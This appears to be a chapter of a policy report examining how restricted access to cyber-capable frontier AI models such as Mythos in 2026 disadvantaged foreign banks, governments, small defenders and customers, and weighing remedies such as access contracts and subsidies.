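The longer a restriction lasts, the more it disadvantages the people it shuts out. A British bank may be unable to test its systems with the model its American competitor uses, and ordinary customers may have to wait for a model's harmless abilities. In 2026, many governments and companies complained publicly about being left out. There is good evidence that developers or the US government excluded them, but much less evidence that the exclusion caused serious damage.

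### Countries that planned to buy AI

Most governments outside the United States and China don't expect to build a leading AI model. Many had planned to rely on models that were good enough and compete on how well their companies used them. Leicht argued in *Cut Off* (May 2026) that this plan was failing because access to the best models would soon be scarce and selective.

Developers have security reasons to limit even honest customers' access. Distillation may leave a leading developer only about six months to earn back its research costs. Leicht expects developers to respond with stricter identity checks and with limits on which countries they serve.

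Chips are also scarce, so every answer from a leading model uses computing time that another customer could have had, whereas an extra copy of an ordinary program costs its maker almost nothing. Falling costs don't help a country that needs the newest model, because last year's abilities get cheaper while the newest models get more expensive. Leicht thinks the US government might put American buyers first, or use access as leverage in unrelated negotiations.

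Events since May support part of this forecast. Within weeks, the US government cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though it cited security rather than trade. But the price of Anthropic's restricted model fell, and anyone could buy the version with safeguards. So far, scarcity has affected AI hacking capabilities much more than AI in general.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects to how the US government decides who gets access. Once officials treat access as a national security matter, a small group can decide it without public debate. The US executive order of June 2026 uses a classified test to decide which models the government may see first, whereas the European Union's AI Office can examine models under powers set out in a published law. A country that is refused access on secret criteria can't tell what it would have to change,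 and has nowhere to appeal.

### Who outside the United States got Mythos

Financial companies were among the first to ask for Mythos Preview. By mid-April, Razorpay, Pine Labs and other Indian payment companies were pressing Anthropic for access so they could test their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Reuters reporters Manikandan and Gopakumar found that India's national payments authority wanted early access too. The Free Press Journal reported in *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* that the Indian government was negotiating with both Washington and Anthropic.

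Japan's three largest banks also asked the US government for access to Mythos. They met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 12 May, and the American side signalled that it would consider their request favourably, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. A day later, Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) cited a source who expected the banks to have the model by the end of the month.

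British banks still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos model at the end of May. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing to share it but the request seemed "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to more than 15 countries. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of them, including France, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea, but none in Africa or Latin America.

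Ten days later, the US export-control order interrupted the expansion, with uneven effects. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept access to the older Mythos Preview. The Next Web (2026) reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access without notice, though accounts differ on whether ENISA had started using the model or was still negotiating. The British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one.

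| Who wanted access | When | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Indian payment companies | April | Some organisations in India joined Glasswing in June |
| Japan's three largest banks | May | A favourable signal from US officials; some organisations in Japan joined in June |
| Large British banks | By May | No Mythos access or timetable in early July, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in June |
| ENISA | Late May | Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only |
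| UK AISI | April | Early tests of Mythos Preview, but reportedly not Mythos 5.1 in September |

Seers reported on 14 July, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, that only a few banks in Britain had the model, mainly the local branches of American ones. That was 14 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, almost halfway through the gap of nearly seven months that ended in November. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited longer: Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* dates the first talks to late May, so with the three-month delay the agency began testing about five months into the gap.

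These delays are well documented, but none of the reports describes an attack that earlier access would have prevented. Other tools also reduced the harm. FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool* reported that in June OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber to nine major British banks, including Lloyds and HSBC.

Countries outside the programme still benefit when its members repair widely used software such as Firefox. But no American partner can search an Indian payment company's private code. For software like this, somebody in the country needs access to the model, or to a service that uses it.

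### Looking for other suppliers

The June order did more lasting damage to trust than its length suggests. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble for sovereign AI* (Nolan, 2026) described the order as the first use of what some had called a "kill switch" over foreign access to American AI.

Governments and companies abroad tried to reduce their dependence. A group of British companies, including BAE Systems, announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk. Lawfare treats the Brazilian and Japanese announcements as responses to the order, but the order probably influenced the marketing more than the models, as with Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

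Few of these projects are likely to match the leading developers soon. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, a paper from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank on transatlantic relations, describes full technological independence as neither achievable nor practical for Europe. It predicts that governments will use European systems for national security data and American ones for most commercial work.

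Chinese open-weight models are the cheapest alternative. Harriet Rees, an AI adviser appointed by the British finance ministry, suggested building relationships with AI companies in China and France as well as developing British models. Users can keep running their copy of an open-weight model if access is later cut off, but the copy becomes outdated if the developer stops publishing new models.

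China may also restrict its best models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which developers would release basic models freely, put advanced ones through a security review and keep the most sensitive inside China. In July, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. In October, CNAS published *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which treats China's draft export controls as a possible shift away from the country's long support for open weights.

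Chinese open-weight releases had not stopped by November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If they do stop, middle powers could depend on decisions in both Washington and Beijing for access to advanced AI. A halt would lengthen the gap between restricted and general availability, but it would also take away many countries' best substitute for an American model.

### Small defenders

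Glasswing's first members were mostly large technology and finance companies. Makers of operational technology, the equipment that controls power plants and factories, complained at industry meetings that they had been excluded. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported their argument that hackers often target this part of critical infrastructure. Anthropic added power, water and hardware organisations in June, so the sector as a whole waited about two months, though individual companies may have waited much longer.

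Ee and Kraprayoon think many hospitals, small utilities and ports have survived with poor security because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If an attack on a clinic took $20,000 worth of an expert's time and earned $10,000 on average, criminals would leave the clinic alone. If AI cut the cost to $2,000, the same attack would make a profit of $8,000.

This danger comes mainly when the gap ends, because until then most criminals lack the restricted model too. During the gap, the clinic loses time it could have used to prepare, but access to the model would not give it much of that time back without staff to run it.

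Volunteer maintainers of open-source software can be worse off when other people get access. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* presented the programme as help for maintainers already struggling with growing numbers of bug reports, many of them written by AI. But Glasswing's own bug reports added to their backlog. In this case, the documented harm comes from giving a few organisations a powerful tool for finding flaws without giving maintainers enough help to fix them.

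Security start-ups face a commercial disadvantage. Leicht describes their disappointment that Anthropic's partners were mostly large American corporations. These included CrowdStrike and Cisco, which sell security products themselves. A start-up could apply to OpenAI's programme, but Anthropic didn't open Mythos applications to security professionals in general until October. Neither Leicht nor the news reports give figures for lost sales.

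Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models reduce these inequalities. But publishing such a model may make matters worse for a clinic that can't use it.

### Delayed benefits for customers

A model withheld for its hacking ability may also be better at programming or medical research. Ordinary customers lost something by waiting two months for Fable 5, but the wait was short compared with the years a new drug usually takes to reach patients. A restriction lasting several years would be harder to justify for a general-purpose model.

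Safeguards still burden users after general release, though less than restricted access does. When Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic told users when it switched requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model, but not when it switched requests that looked like attempted distillation. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), AI researchers objected that this misled users and hampered open-source research. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after launch. Before then, a researcher running a legitimate experiment could have unknowingly measured the wrong model, spoiling the results.

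Restricted access also makes developers' claims harder to check, a complaint Schneier made about Glasswing's figures. According to RUSI, even official testers have no agreed definition of adequate access. In its code of practice, the EU asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term.

### Power in fewer hands

The Stimson Center, an American foreign policy think tank, argues that restrictions move power to a few developers and government agencies. A developer that controls access decides who may use the strongest model and which questions the model will answer. A government can use controls meant for safety to punish a company that displeases it. The center also worries that restricting access takes money and attention away from patching software and strengthening infrastructure.

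The evidence for the shift in control is strong. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members, and the US government later decided when Anthropic could serve foreign customers. The evidence that restriction diverts money is weaker. The Stimson Center cites the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from CISA, the federal agency that helps protect infrastructure from cyberattacks. But the Center doesn't show that the savings would pay for access controls, or that CISA would have kept the money if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone.

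The think tank accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. It worries more that later developers will copy the restriction for worse reasons. In June it predicted that an equivalent open model would appear within a year, and Moonshot released one in less than five months.

Intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret so they can use them for spying. Leicht points out that the NSA would like to know which of its secret flaws a new model can find, so it can use them before anyone patches them. The agency also takes part in the government's early review of models, so it could have a reason and an opportunity to delay a release that would help defenders. Leicht presents this as an incentive and gives no evidence that the NSA has acted on it with an AI model.

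RUSI also sees a risk that governments will shape developers' products through private negotiations. Without shared rules, each company has to bargain alone, and one that has already fallen out with officials has little power to refuse their demands. Anthropic was in that position in 2026, after a dispute with the Pentagon led the government to label it a supply-chain risk. Companies could cite a published standard when resisting such demands, although they might still give in to protect valuable contracts.

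### Whether withholding a model is good marketing

RUSI notes that some people saw the Mythos announcement as a publicity stunt. It did attract attention, and in the following weeks banks and governments on several continents asked to use the model, which wasn't available for them to buy. Being a trusted partner of the US government can also help a developer win public contracts and make it harder for rivals to compete.

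A limited release may also have suited Anthropic because it would need fewer chips than a general one. Leicht writes that the company was so short of chips that it was looking for spare capacity in other data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI. Anthropic might have struggled to serve everyone even if it had thought the model was safe.

But the capability was real. AISI's tests and Mozilla's repairs to Firefox are evidence of this from outside Anthropic, and the company gave up two months of general sales. Leicht also thinks OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.5-Cyber makes it less likely that the restriction was just marketing. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI could benefit from exclusivity in the same way. Caution and commercial interest probably both played a part, but their relative importance is hard to judge from outside.

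In July, some people similarly accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Anthropic denied it. The danger may justify the mandatory safety tests Anthropic favours, but they would still tend to give it and other companies that sell closed models a commercial advantage, because publishers of open weights can't rely on filters and monitoring to pass.

### Whether wider access and subsidies are enough

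Supporters of restriction reply that access programmes have widened, and Anthropic said in June that it intended to expand access much further outside the United States. This counters the claim that restricted access must stay limited to a few large companies, but it doesn't help defenders who get access only after attackers have an equivalent model.

Supporters of restricted access also reply that a short delay costs less than a wave of attacks. Suppose withholding a model costs its potential users $1 billion a month for two months, and a wave of attacks would cost $50 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that wave by more than four percentage points. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows why even a small reduction in risk could justify a short restriction. However, it does not include how the costs are distributed, and a start-up that loses a contract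 because of the delay is not compensated by the hospitals that avoid an attack.

Subsidies could correct some of this. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that banks, pension funds and other investors help pay for defence, because they would lose money if attackers undermined the software that markets depend on. Cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. If the total were $300 billion, a 1% rise would cost $3 billion, more than 80 times the $35 million in credits that Anthropic offered in August for securing open-source software.

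Countries would need firmer guarantees than a place in a company's programme. Leicht proposes that US allies offer cheap energy to American data centres in return for a contractual right to the newest models. A company that broke the contract would lose its power supply and much of its investment. The US government could still order a company to stop serving foreigners, but the American companies that had paid for the data centres would then oppose the order.

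Such a contract would make a cut-off more expensive but not impossible. RUSI cites Microsoft's similar promise to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. A lawsuit could easily last longer than the gap, so a foreign hospital might regain access only after attackers already had an equivalent model.

RUSI would first ask governments and developers to publish what triggers a review and what a trusted partner has to do. Full international standards could follow later. The European Commission is working on its own plan for structured access, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. This could help European agencies meet a developer's security requirements, but it can't oblige an American company to provide its newest model.

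The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic forum and common access rules for allies. It notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control important parts of the chip supply chain, so American export controls can't work well without them. These countries could therefore ask for guaranteed access in return for enforcing the controls. If the United States keeps cutting them off without warning, they will have less reason to help it slow the developers whose open-weight models make restricted capabilities generally available.
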